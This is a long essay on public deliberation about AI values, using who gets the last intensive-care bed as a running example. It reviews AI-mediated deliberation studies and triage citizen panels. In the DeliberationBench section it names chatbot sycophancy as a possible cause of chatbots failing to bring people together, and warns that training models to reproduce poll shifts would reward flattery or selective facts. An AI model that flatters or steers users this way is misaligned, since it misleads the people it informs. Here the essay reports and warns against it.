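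In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. Its 2025 survey on the Model Spec was much simpler than most of those prototypes. The 2023 grant call had defined a democratic process as one in which a representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides on an outcome, but the survey's participants did none of these things.

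Researchers have kept developing some of the methods. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) gives each statement a cost, so that the space an opinion takes up reflects how many people hold it. The legal scholarship in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* led to a collaboration with the Case Law team. When Klingefjord and colleagues published their paper, they had begun training a model on a larger moral graph but did not know whether people would prefer using it.

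### Whether AI can make deliberation cheap

Public consultation on a list of relevant features can be very slow. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules considered time on the waiting list and expected years of life, and critics asked whether they were unfair to older people. After many rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and others, a new formula weighed ten variables. The formula was widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

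Fishkin argues that any democratic process has trouble achieving three things together: including a great many people, counting them equally, and having them think carefully. A referendum includes many people but doesn't have them think carefully, while a deliberative poll involves relatively few. If software could do the work of moderators and drafters, thousands of small groups could deliberate at once.

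The best-known test of this idea is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that people reasoning under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*) tested it on 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. Each member wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system then produced revised statements for another vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

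To compare the system with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offered them a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Outside raters saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The system's speed is a more important result for large-scale deliberation, since it wrote in seconds what took the human mediators minutes. It was built on Chinchilla, a model from 2022, so a current model would probably write better statements.

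Groups preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. Their criticisms contributed to this preference, not just the effort they had invested by then. In a separate experiment, groups also preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions by a version of the system that was not given them.

Members' opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger one's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 and an evenly split group scores zero. Scores rose after people used the system, but not after they read one another's opinions without a mediator. The researchers repeated the experiment with a sample chosen by lot to reflect the UK population and found similar results.

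The drawback for setting a standard is that the system writes a paragraph most of the group can endorse, such as "dependants may matter in exceptional cases", which a tester cannot turn into a pass or a fail. The paragraph also does not show how many people held each view. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinion in proportion, but revised ones gave the minority extra weight. Asking members to vote on each feature afterwards would solve both problems.

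The participants also never spoke to one another and had no chance to question experts. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* objects that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. This objection also bears on the quality of the answers, because a written statement that others disagree is easier to ignore than a person asking why. Tessler, Evans and colleagues regard the system as one part of a larger process in which people or other software gather opinions and manage live discussion. AI mediation can therefore save money on drafting, but not on finding, informing and convening a representative group.

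### Replacing the group with a chatbot

Having each person discuss the question alone with a chatbot would cost even less. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether this changes opinions in the same way as a deliberative poll. They took 65 proposals from four American polls run by Fishkin's lab, about half of them from Meta's 2023 forum and the rest on taxes, benefits, elections and energy. They recruited 4,088 Americans to discuss one of 12 topics with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, except for a control group of a quarter of the participants, who talked to the chatbot about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic before and after the conversation, which lasted about ten minutes on average.

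Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the deliberative polls. The link was statistically significant for both Meta's questions and the others, and there was no sign of it in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants enjoyed some much more than others.

This is encouraging, but it concerns average changes over many proposals and does not show that a chatbot would reproduce a panel's answer on a particular one. The polls are also noisy, since few of the shifts among Americans in Meta's forum were large enough to rule out chance. Hewitt and colleagues note that such noise probably makes the link look weaker than it is. The noise also means that nobody knows precisely what shift the chatbot should match for most of Meta's proposals.

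Opinions moved closer together in the deliberative polls but not after the chatbot conversations. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation, which measures how far apart people's answers are, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 in the polls and hardly changed after the chats. Because the rise in spread after the chats was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), the results are weak evidence that chatbots drive people apart and better evidence that they failed to bring people together.

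A wider spread of scores can keep a feature off the list of irrelevant features even when the average stays the same. Suppose people score from 0 to 10 whether age should count, and age is listed as irrelevant if at least 85 percent score it below 5. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 2, raising the standard deviation from 2.9 to 3.1 cuts that share from 85 to 83 percent. This increase in spread is about the size of the gap between the polls and the chats, so the choice of method would matter mainly for features near the threshold.

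Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do. They did not test this. If they are right, people on either side of the question of whether parents deserve priority would come away with better arguments for their own view. They might feel better informed without having had to answer the other side. However, the researchers gave the models almost no instructions, and a chatbot told to make the best case against each user's view might do better. An experiment could compare that chatbot with a group discussion and with a written briefing. Until someone runs it, a chatbot is a reasonable way to brief people before they meet, but probably not a good substitute for the meeting.

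Hewitt and colleagues advise against using their benchmark to close the gap by training a model until its conversations shift opinion exactly as the polls did. Two processes can move opinion equally far in the same direction for different reasons, and the case for deliberative polls rests on people changing their minds because of arguments they accept. Training on the size and direction of the shift would reward flattery or selective facts as much as good arguments if they produced the same result. It would also penalise a model for giving accurate information that the poll's briefing had left out, if that information moved people the other way. And a model trained to reproduce old results could make its users' answers about age or parenthood look like the product of deliberation, even though no panel had ever discussed those topics.

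## The case against letting the public decide which features count

Surveys, deliberative polls, assemblies and collective constitutions all treat the public's view as a good basis for a list of irrelevant features. Some philosophers object that relevance is a moral question, and that finding out what people think, however carefully, doesn't answer it.

### The argument from moral error

The objection runs as follows:

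1. Whether a feature is morally relevant to a verdict does not depend on what people think.
2. Majorities have sometimes been badly wrong about it. Whole societies have accepted slavery and racial discrimination, for example.
3. A public process can therefore at best provide evidence about which features are relevant, and an auditor who has better evidence should follow that instead.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) points out that no set of purely factual statements implies that anyone ought to do anything. If 80 percent of a panel would ignore a patient's income, that is a fact about the panel, and it doesn't follow that a hospital ought to ignore income. One premise that would justify the inference is that machines ought to reflect the values people actually hold, but Kim and colleagues reject it because people often behave in ways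 that no machine should copy. Deliberation doesn't remove the problem, since what people think after a weekend of discussion is also a fact about them.

Kim and colleagues apply the point to the Moral Machine. If people in some culture valued members of an ethnic minority less, cars built on their preferences would have the same bias. The website's dilemmas never mentioned ethnicity, but leaving it out was itself an ethical choice, which the designers made without asking the public.

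Defenders of public input sometimes answer that a large group is more reliable than its members. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the conditions for this. If 41 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be wrong about 90 percent of the time, and adding voters raises that figure.

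People who grew up in the same culture may well share its mistakes. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, imagine a society that wrongly favours saving the young because it glorifies youth or values people for their future productivity. They argue that someone could reasonably think favouring the young is wrong, and would then have no reason to trust the majority's judgment on it. They don't themselves claim that it is wrong.

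The sceptic still has to say where better evidence would come from. Moral experts are an obvious candidate, but Schuster and Kilov note that there is no agreed way to identify them. When two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can show who is right, but moral disputes have no equivalent test. Kim and colleagues are also doubtful, citing research in which irrelevant details swayed people's moral intuitions and professional ethicists' intuitions differed little from everyone else's. They would start from principles instead, such as respect for autonomy, and use facts about people only to check whether an action satisfies those principles. But philosophers disagree about principles too, so the sceptic's argument works only for features where there are firmer grounds for a rule than any vote could provide.

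### Outvoted minorities

Even if majorities are usually right, their mistakes may fall mainly on people too few to correct them. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that relying on the majority's moral intuitions can lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities.

Research on intensive care suggests this risk is real. For *The importance of citizenship for deserving COVID-19 treatment* (2022), Helbling, Maxwell and colleagues asked about 17,000 people in Germany which of two Covid-19 patients should be admitted first. The patients' profiles varied at random in seven features. Immigrants with a residence permit were 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen than German citizens. The profiles stated each patient's chance of survival, so respondents did not need to use citizenship to estimate it. Only about a fifth of respondents had been born abroad or had a parent who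 was.

Averaging everyone's views looks like a fair compromise, but it can leave a minority with less influence than its numbers would suggest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal to estimate how much weight each visitor to the Moral Machine gave to every feature, and then average the weights. They modelled two groups, each united internally, and treated each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more cases the groups disagree about. The average is a third arrow somewhere between them, and

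minority's share of disputed cases = angle from majority's arrow to average ÷ angle between the two groups' arrows.

Suppose the minority makes up 30 percent of the population. If the groups disagree about half of all possible cases, the minority gets its way in about 26 percent of the disputed ones. If they disagree about five-sixths of cases, its share falls to about 13 percent, because the opposing parts of the arrows largely cancel out and the remainder points mostly in the majority's direction.

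The majority can do even better by exaggerating. Feffer and colleagues found that it can always choose answers that make the average match what it really wants. In any pure equilibrium, where neither group could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. A simple vote on each feature has the same result in this model without anyone having to lie.

One alternative is to pick a person at random and use that person's weights. A minority would then have a chance of winning proportional to its size, and nobody would have a reason to exaggerate. But this would work badly in a hospital. If the hospital drew a new person for each decision, identical patients could get different results, and if it drew only once, every decision would depend on one person's opinions.

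*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes Anthropic's collective constitution as a kind of majority rule too. That is a little unfair, since group-aware consensus gives smaller groups some protection. But the groups are made up of people who vote alike, and an ethnic minority may not form one. If an ethnic minority made up 5 percent of one group and opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.95.

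Feffer and colleagues still want developers to consult people, but they want disadvantaged communities to have an effective voice and participants to deliberate instead of just feeding their preferences into a formula. Deliberation gives a minority a chance to persuade the others. But in an assembly of 40 that mirrors the population, a 5 percent minority gets two seats and will lose the vote if persuasion fails.

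### Himmelreich against "democratizing AI"

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. The paper makes five objections to wider participation: it doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy, it duplicates existing government, it uses so many resources that it leads to injustice, it is morally short-sighted and creates new oversights, and it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompted the call. Himmelreich would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

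In the hospital bed case, that could mean improving how a health ministry writes its triage rules instead of convening a separate panel. The objection that a panel would duplicate existing institutions is persuasive where a country already has a working law against discrimination. It is weaker where those institutions have left a gap, as in Germany after the Constitutional Court struck down the law on intensive care. The objection about resources is stronger against consulting everyone about everything than against paying one panel to consider one list.

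Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, replies that Himmelreich mainly thinks of democracy as elections or adding up preferences. In that kind of democracy, majority rule can indeed shut out marginalised people and worsen injustice. Lin thinks mini-publics are more promising, because a moderator can reduce power imbalances and members have to consider one another's reasons, but also asks who chooses the questions and whether anyone will act on the answers. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, likewise accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks, but reject eight common arguments against it as misconceptions.

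Lin's reply only partly succeeds, because members of an assembly usually still vote at the end. Requiring a large majority, as Snohomish County did, protects minorities only if the default is right. If the hospital may use any feature unless 80 percent of members vote to exclude it, just over a fifth of the members can keep a feature that harms a minority. If the hospital may use only the features that 80 percent vote to allow, the same share can block such a feature.

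### Better answers, or a right to a say

So far the dispute has mostly been about whether the public gives good answers, but people might be entitled to a say even if experts would do slightly better. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish *instrumental* reasons for public input, based on its results, from *non-instrumental* reasons, based on the idea that leaving the public out is wrong in itself.

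They consider two instrumental reasons for public input and find that both need more support than their advocates have given. The first is that people know what is good for them better than experts do. Experts may be biased against some groups, but a defender of public input has to show how large that bias is, show that the public doesn't share it, and explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. The second is the wisdom of crowds. Real voters rarely meet all the conditions of the jury theorem, and the theorem could also support a panel made up only of experts. It also assumes that the question has a right answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants a vote because they doubt that it has one.

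A more promising instrumental argument is that a diverse group can notice what similar people overlook. Lin expects such groups to draw up more comprehensive principles than technology companies have. In the hospital, a wheelchair user might see that a triage score treats a lifelong condition as a sign of decline, which a committee of doctors might miss. This is a reason to include people who will raise such objections, but not a reason to let the majority decide. The doctors can judge the wheelchair user's point on its merits, however many people voted for it.

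The non-instrumental case starts from disagreement. Reasonable people differ about which features matter, and nobody can prove their own theory correct, so nobody can justify imposing a rule on others just by pointing to its truth. If everyone affected has a say in the rule, that may justify it politically instead. Steingrüber and Baum think the best version of this argument is about coercion. To succeed, it has to establish four things:

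1. The people who set an AI system's rules can coerce its users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process would justify it.
4. Leaving the rules to experts could not prevent the problem.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four. Their example for the first is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or walk to the shop, nobody has coerced the owner. That also weakens the fourth claim, because experts could write the rules for every system as long as people had several systems to choose from. This is a good answer for chatbots, but a poor one for the hospital. A patient who needs the last bed cannot shop around for an AI system with different views on age. (Someone might still object that refusing a patient a bed isn't coercion, since one of the two has to go without.)

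The second claim fails if experts can justify their choice without being certain that it is right. They could score each option under several moral theories and weight the scores by how likely each theory is to be true. Suppose an ethicist thinks there is a 60 percent chance that parenthood is irrelevant, in which case giving parents priority would be a wrong of size 10, and a 40 percent chance that it is relevant, in which case ignoring it would be a wrong of size 20. The expected wrong is 6 for counting parenthood and 8 for ignoring it, so the ethicist should count it despite thinking it is probably irrelevant. But somebody has to supply these numbers, and people who disagree about parenthood will probably disagree about them too.

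As for the third claim, a fair vote or an inclusive discussion rests on moral assumptions that some people may reasonably reject. The standards everyone can accept may also be too minimal to guide a system. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the scoring removed the disputed rules.

The way the public is consulted also affects whether people have reason to accept the result. Schuster and Kilov imagine a public divided over whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. If people debate the question and then vote in a referendum, the losers have a good political reason to accept the result even if they think it is morally wrong. They have no such reason if developers instead train a system on thousands of people's choices between patients, because the participants never knew what rule they were helping to set. Discussing and then voting on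 an explicit list of features is much closer to the referendum.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them. For example, the public could say which reasons are relevant, and experts could then add missing reasons or veto some. Legal rights can similarly limit a public process by excluding certain questions before anyone votes.

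### Ethnicity

The sceptic has the stronger argument about ethnicity, at least where a system would use it against a minority. Chan and colleagues' open-ended survey suggests that most people would probably consider ethnicity irrelevant anyway. Kappes, Zohny and colleagues (2022), in *Race and resource allocation*, surveyed 2,580 adults in the United States and Britain and asked about half of them to allocate a ventilator. When a white patient and one from a racial minority had the same chance of survival, 69 percent chose to toss a coin, and the rest split almost evenly between the two patients. In Britain, 73 percent of white participants and 72 percent of those from ethnic minorities chose the coin, so the majority would not have outvoted the minority on this question.

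But if a panel did vote to let hospitals put minority patients last, an auditor should conclude that something had gone wrong with the panel, not that ethnicity was relevant. The case against using ethnicity this way is stronger than the case for trusting any method of consulting the public, so a vote could add little support for the rule and might remove it. Citizenship is not the same as ethnicity, but the German results on citizenship show why a minority might not want to take that risk.

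A democrat can soundly agree that the panel should not be able to change the rule, and can point out that elected parliaments wrote many of the laws against discrimination. But a democrat who takes this position accepts the sceptic's main claim about this entry, that the panel should not decide it.

Some scholars proposed giving ethnic minority patients extra priority to correct an injustice, because Covid-19 had killed a disproportionate number of them in both countries. When Kappes and colleagues asked the other half of their sample about vaccines for two people at equal medical risk, 44 percent chose the person from a minority, 7 percent chose the white person and 49 percent tossed a coin. Among British participants, 22 percent of those from minorities and 7 percent of those who were white gave a minority patient the ventilator even when that patient's chance of survival was 10 points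 lower.

If an invariance test lists ethnicity, a system fails it by favouring minority patients as well as by putting them last. The sceptic is certain only that putting them last is wrong. Reasonable people disagree about favouring them, so the auditor needs some other way to decide whether the test should forbid it.

### Dependants

The sceptic has no comparably secure rule about dependants. In Helbling and colleagues' survey, having no school-aged children lowered a patient's chance of being chosen by 21 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26-point effect of having a 20 percent chance of survival instead of 80 percent. The British Medical Association's guidance gives parents no priority. People who want to count dependants can argue that a parent's death also harms the children, while their opponents can argue that a hospital should not treat a childless person's life as worth less.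 Neither view resembles the discredited prejudices on which the argument from moral error relies.

There may still be a right answer about dependants, as the sceptic's first premise implies. But if an ethicist and a panel disagree about it, no test comparable to a biopsy can show that the ethicist is right, and there is no special reason to run everyone else's hospital by the ethicist's theory.

The minority-protection argument is also weaker here, because there is less reason to suspect the majority of self-interest. Most German adults don't have school-aged children, so respondents were largely favouring a group they didn't belong to, whereas with citizenship they were mostly favouring their own. Childless patients could still lose out, and a panel should hear from them before it votes.

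A panel could also decide what the entry means. Helbling and colleagues asked about school-aged children, while Street, Street and Flynn (2021), in *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, asked Australians to choose between patients who differed in whether they were caregivers. Someone caring for a disabled parent might count as having a dependant under the second description but not the first. An ethicist could draft both versions of the rule and explain what each implies. The panel could then choose between them or decide that the hospital should ignore dependants.

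## Does deliberation change which features people count?

The forums on chatbots asked how a product should behave. Asking a panel whether a named feature should affect a decision is a better test of whether deliberation changes which features people count, and several healthcare panels have considered age. In London, where the organisers recorded opinions throughout, most participants opposed counting age for its own sake both before and after deliberating, but their views changed on things that age predicts, such as how long a patient has left to live.

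### The London workshops

In August and September 2020, between the first two waves of Covid-19, King's College London and the research company Ipsos MORI held four two-hour online workshops on who should get intensive care if beds ran short. Ipsos MORI recruited 25 residents of two London boroughs, filling quotas for age, ethnicity, education and other characteristics, and 22 of them took part. Kuylen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, describe four principles that the participants discussed:

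- "Fair innings" puts the young first, so that they can reach later stages of life.
- "Life projects" puts the young and middle-aged first, so that they can raise children or build a career.
- "Maximise life-years" puts first whoever is likely to live longest.
- The egalitarian principle ignores personal characteristics and uses a lottery or the order of arrival.

Participants rejected the first two from the start and did not change their minds. They thought that age alone reveals too little about a patient's condition and that older people's lives matter just as much. Many were retired or close to it, and objected that retirement is when people finally have time for their own projects. By the second workshop, they were comparing age discrimination to race and gender discrimination.

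Their views on other features changed more. Participants had not known that "frailty" was a medical term, and came to accept it as evidence about a patient's chance of survival. They distrusted quality of life at first because it seemed too subjective, but increasingly accepted it as a way to choose between patients with very similar medical conditions. "First come, first served" seemed the fairest rule to them until they considered that people with better access to a hospital would get there sooner.

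*Resource allocation, age and COVID-19* (Carroll, Juliette and Cooper, 2020) prints every participant's answers to five short surveys, one taken before the workshops and one after each session. The table covers the 21 people who answered both the first and last surveys.

| Who should get treatment first? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The young, so they can reach later life stages | 1 | 0 |
| The young and middle-aged, so they can meet their life goals | 3 | 2 |
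| Patients with the longest life expectancy, to save the most life-years | 2 | 12 |
| Nobody, on the basis of age or any other personal characteristic | 12 | 7 |
| Don't know, or too hard to choose | 3 | 0 |

Only four people chose an explicitly age-based rule before the workshops, and two did so afterwards. One of those two also wrote that they hated the thought of an elderly person missing out on treatment because of age, so they may not have meant their answer. If the organisers had wanted to know only whether age should count for its own sake, they would have learned much the same from the first survey as from the last.

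The main change was a rise in support for life expectancy. Between the first survey and the last, ten people moved to that option and nobody left it. Five of the ten had started out wanting to ignore age and every other personal characteristic. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a result this one-sided would happen about one time in 500, but that calculation assumes people change their minds independently, and people who have been talking to one another don't.

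The cause of the change is unclear. Support for the life-expectancy option had already risen from two people to seven after the first evening of presentations and short group discussions, so information may have mattered as much as argument. There was no control group to show how far opinion would have shifted anyway during those weeks of the pandemic. Some answers were also unsettled, since five of the 21 people changed theirs between the last two surveys, which were two days apart.

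### Saving lives or saving years of life

The survey results are hard to reconcile with one of Kuylen and colleagues' main findings, that participants preferred saving the most lives to saving the most years of life. This is partly because the questionnaire had no option for saving the most lives. Of the 12 people who ended up choosing life expectancy, three explicitly endorsed maximising life-years in their written comments, but others mentioned only the chance of survival, and one wanted beds to go to those who needed them most. Another participant, who chose to ignore personal characteristics, wrote that the NHS should save as many lives as possible, whatever the patients' ages. The evidence for a preference for lives over life-years therefore comes from what people said in the workshops, and the survey cannot show how many of them shared it.

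The two patients competing for a bed have the same chance of survival according to their files, so whether age matters depends on which of these aims the hospital has. If it wants to save the most lives, it has no reason to prefer either patient, and age is irrelevant. If it wants to save the most years of life, it should choose the 45-year-old, who can expect to live longer than the 70-year-old.

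The philosopher Julian Savulescu and others argue that a rule based on the chance of survival already disadvantages older people indirectly, so a hospital that accepts it has no good reason to reject life expectancy. Kuylen and colleagues give two replies, one of which is that counting life expectancy comes closer to direct discrimination, because being older almost by definition means being closer to death. But one of the workshops' own case studies shows that counting life expectancy is not the same as counting age. It paired a 15-year-old with muscular dystrophy, who would live to 25 at most, with a healthy 50-year-old woman who could expect to reach 83. Fair innings favours the teenager, while maximising life-years favours the woman.

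The other reply is that saving a life has the same value however long the person lives afterwards. Most participants agreed, but probably within limits. They accepted that a patient who would die anyway should not take up a bed, and one person who put survival first saw little sense in treating people unlikely to live "much beyond treatment". A hospital that counts lives saved therefore still has to decide how long a patient must live to count as saved.

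In the final session, the organisers asked participants to try to agree on one principle. Carroll and colleagues report that the participants reached no consensus, though nobody seemed to find any of the three remaining approaches unacceptable. These were survival, order of arrival, and putting the most vulnerable first, which the participants had proposed themselves. For some, putting the most vulnerable first meant favouring older people because the virus was more dangerous to them. Others thought that favouring any group would be discrimination. Kuylen and colleagues describe the outcome as a "multifaceted consensus" on balancing equality, efficiency and vulnerability. That is a fair summary of what mattered to the group, but people who agree on all three values can still disagree about which patient should get a bed.

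The London results are similar to those of Chan and colleagues' ventilator survey, in which about a fifth of respondents to the rating scale thought that being older should count against a patient. Four of the 21 Londoners, also about a fifth, first chose an age-based rule, and two chose one at the end. This doesn't show that deliberation halves support for such rules, because the difference is only two people and the two studies asked different questions. The survey's respondents rated one feature at a time, whereas the Londoners had to choose a single rule, and one of the options combined age with every other personal characteristic. The two inner-city boroughs are also unlikely to be typical of the country. A comparison with Wilkinson and colleagues has similar problems, and their survey closed two months before the workshops began. A clean comparison would need a control group.

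### NICE's Citizens Council

The National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) advised the NHS on which treatments to provide. In 2003, it asked its Citizens Council, made up of 30 members of the public, the broader question of whether age should play a role in treatment decisions, and in what circumstances.

HSJ (2003), a magazine for health service managers, reported in July that the council had not found it possible "to give a yes or no answer". One difficulty was that a person's biological age can differ from their age in years. NICE's chief executive said the institute was taking steps to help firm up some of the issues before the final report. By the end of a second meeting in November, according to the NICE Citizens Council (2003), every member thought that NICE should take age into account in some circumstances. The council had moved from no overall answer to a conditional one,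 with some encouragement from NICE, which had asked the question.

The Independent's *NHS can discriminate on age grounds, says watchdog* reports that the council spelled out the condition in a later document. Age could count where it was "an indicator of benefit or risk", but health should not be valued more at some ages than at others. A doctor could use age to predict how well a drug will work, but not to value a young person's recovery above an old person's.

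*Age equality in UK healthcare policy and decision-making*, a review of policy documents and research, traces this distinction through NICE's 2008 guidance and into its current manuals. The 2008 guidance warned against restricting care simply because of age, but allowed age to count when it reliably indicated risk or the likely response to treatment, or when there was no suitable alternative marker.

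In the hospital bed case, this rule would mainly let age count when the file omits the chance of survival. But NICE was deciding which treatments the health service should offer to groups of patients. A panel might accept an age limit for a drug that rarely works in older people and still refuse to let age decide between two individual patients, so an auditor should not simply apply the rule from one kind of decision to the other.

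### Forums in Maryland and Texas

In the largest of these exercises, researchers held 15 forums across Maryland between May 2012 and May 2014 on who should get a ventilator in a severe flu pandemic. Eight were for the public and seven for health and disaster workers, with 324 participants in total. *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) presents the findings and recommends rules based on them.

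In 2018, some of the same researchers repeated the exercise with 30 people in Central Texas, nearly half of them Hispanic. Over about seven hours, participants read a background paper, heard a presentation, discussed six principles in groups of four to seven and questioned a panel of experts. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020) compares the two states. The table shows how often people thought each principle should guide decisions. It omits intermediate answers.

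| Who gets priority | Maryland: often or always | Maryland: never or rarely | Texas: often or always | Texas: never or rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to survive the current illness | 71% | 8% | 87% | 7% |
| Those likely to live longest | 56% | 16% | 50% | 27% |
| Those of value to others in the pandemic | 48% | 21% | 40% | 20% |
| Those who have lived through the fewest life stages | 30% | 28% | 33% | 30% |
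| Those who arrive first | 21% | 48% | 27% | 40% |
| Those who win a lottery | 4% | 82% | 10% | 80% |

The table gives only one set of answers for each state, so it does not show whether anyone changed their mind. It does show that people who had deliberated were divided over age. In Maryland, 30 percent wanted life stage to count often or always, 28 percent wanted it to count rarely or never, and the remaining 42 percent gave an answer in between or none at all. The Texans' reasons help explain why so many avoided the extremes. They thought it important to put children first but found the later stages of life harder to tell apart, and some objected that older people have knowledge worth preserving. Someone with these views might choose a 5-year-old over a 70-year-old but see no reason to choose a 45-year-old over a 70-year-old, a difference that is lost when a list of features says only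 "age".

More than half of the Marylanders also wanted priority to go often or always to those likely to live longest, but many of the Londoners resisted this idea in discussion. *Health Care Decisions in Disasters* (2019), a report on another set of American forums, describes mixed views on the same idea and broad support for considering whether a patient would survive at all. Panels in different places therefore seem to agree that short-term survival matters but disagree about whether to count the years a patient would live after that, which is the question that decides between the 45-year-old and the 70-year-old.

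Place also affected which other features people counted. The Texans often came back to the subject of family, and some wanted to know whether a patient was a mother. Schoch-Spana and colleagues link this to the importance of family in Mexican American culture and in the region. The responses of thirty volunteers can't show that Texans care more about dependants than other Americans do, but they give a hospital a reason to hesitate before adopting a list that a panel elsewhere drew up.

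Deliberation did not remove every prejudice. Some people in the Maryland forums objected to prisoners or undocumented immigrants getting a ventilator before people they considered more deserving. Some did not want Maryland's ventilators to go to patients from West Virginia or Pennsylvania. Participants also insisted that access should depend on need, not on wealth or political connections, and worried that the uninsured would lose out. These were comments in group discussions, so it is unclear how many people agreed with them.

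After the forums, experts turned the findings into recommendations that went against the participants on one point. When patients' prospects were too similar to tell apart, Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues recommended a lottery rather than first come, first served, though 82 percent of participants thought a lottery should rarely or never be used. The survey did not ask about lotteries as a last resort, which some participants might have accepted. Like the critics of public input, the experts held that public opinion alone cannot settle what is right, but they thought consulting people could reveal considerations experts had undervalued or missed. Biddison, Gwon and Schoch-Spana (2018) concluded in *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* that policymakers should know where the values of the public and front-line clinicians differ from expert guidance.

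### Triage protocols in Quebec and Ontario

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Quebec and Ontario drew up protocols for rationing intensive care. The protocols used a patient's risk of dying within 12 months and did not count years of life beyond that. As the shortage worsened, hospitals would first withhold critical care from patients with a risk above 80 percent, then from those above 50 percent, and finally from those above 30 percent.

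Ontario would break ties by lottery, while Quebec's tiebreakers also included stage of life and whether the patient was a front-line health worker. If the two patients in the running example had the same 12-month risk, age would make no difference in Ontario, but in Quebec the 45-year-old would probably get the bed. An invariance test that listed age as irrelevant would fail a system for following Quebec's rules.

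*Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how 20 people from Quebec and 27 from Ontario discussed such protocols in 2022. The researchers recruited participants from a polling company's online panel and excluded anyone working in health or social care. Participants spent a day online learning from eight experts and, a week later, half a day deliberating.

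Most supported having a protocol and giving priority to the patients most likely to survive. They were cool towards a lottery at first, but accepted it as a last resort. When the organisers asked what else should count, three features caused disagreement:

- **Vaccination.** Some participants thought that people who had refused a vaccine should have lower priority. One of them would have made an exception for Indigenous people, who had good reason to distrust the government. Others replied that hospitals treat drunk drivers, and that it is not a doctor's job to investigate how patients came to need care.
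- **Pregnancy.** Some wanted pregnant women to go first because two lives were at stake, and one specified that this should apply only when the chances of survival were equal.
- **Disadvantage.** Participants from Ontario were particularly concerned about discrimination against Indigenous people, and some wanted to give them priority. One objected that this was a political problem that hospitals should not try to solve.

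None of the three had unanimous support. Bouthillier and colleagues analysed themes in the transcripts instead of counting votes, so their results show the arguments on each side but not which side was larger or whether anyone changed sides.

### "It depends" as an answer

People on these panels often explained when, or for what reason, a feature could count, rather than giving a flat yes or no. NICE's council accepted age as evidence of benefit or risk. The Londoners accepted frailty because it predicts survival, and quality of life mainly for close calls. One Canadian would have counted pregnancy only when choosing between patients with equal chances, and another would have counted vaccination for some groups but not others. These answers are more useful to an auditor than a list of features, because they distinguish using a feature as a proxy from valuing one person above another.

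Participants did not give conditional answers about every feature. The Londoners rejected fair innings outright, and nobody in Maryland seems to have wanted wealth to count under any conditions. People may attach conditions to a feature mainly when it predicts something they care about.

It is less clear whether deliberation produced these conditions. The organisers in London, Maryland and Texas gave people principles to discuss, each with a reason, so participants unsurprisingly gave reasons in their answers. People can also give reasons without discussion, as respondents to Chan and colleagues' open-ended survey did when they defended the use of age on medical grounds. A questionnaire that asked about age separately for files with and without a stated chance of survival might have shown the same distinction at much lower cost.

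The evidence is also limited. Even a simple random sample would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points with 22 people and about 14 with 47, and these panels were not simple random samples. *Including the public in pandemic planning*, a study of similar forums, accepts that views expressed in small groups may not be representative. Maryland's forums were much larger, but nearly half were for professionals. None of these healthcare exercises had a control group.

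### Panels on AI that makes decisions about people

One participant in Quebec suggested leaving triage to artificial intelligence, arguing that human decision-makers always leave room for bias. Someone would still have to decide which facts the system may use. Three panels have discussed AI systems that make or inform decisions about people. Two of them had control groups, which the healthcare panels lacked.

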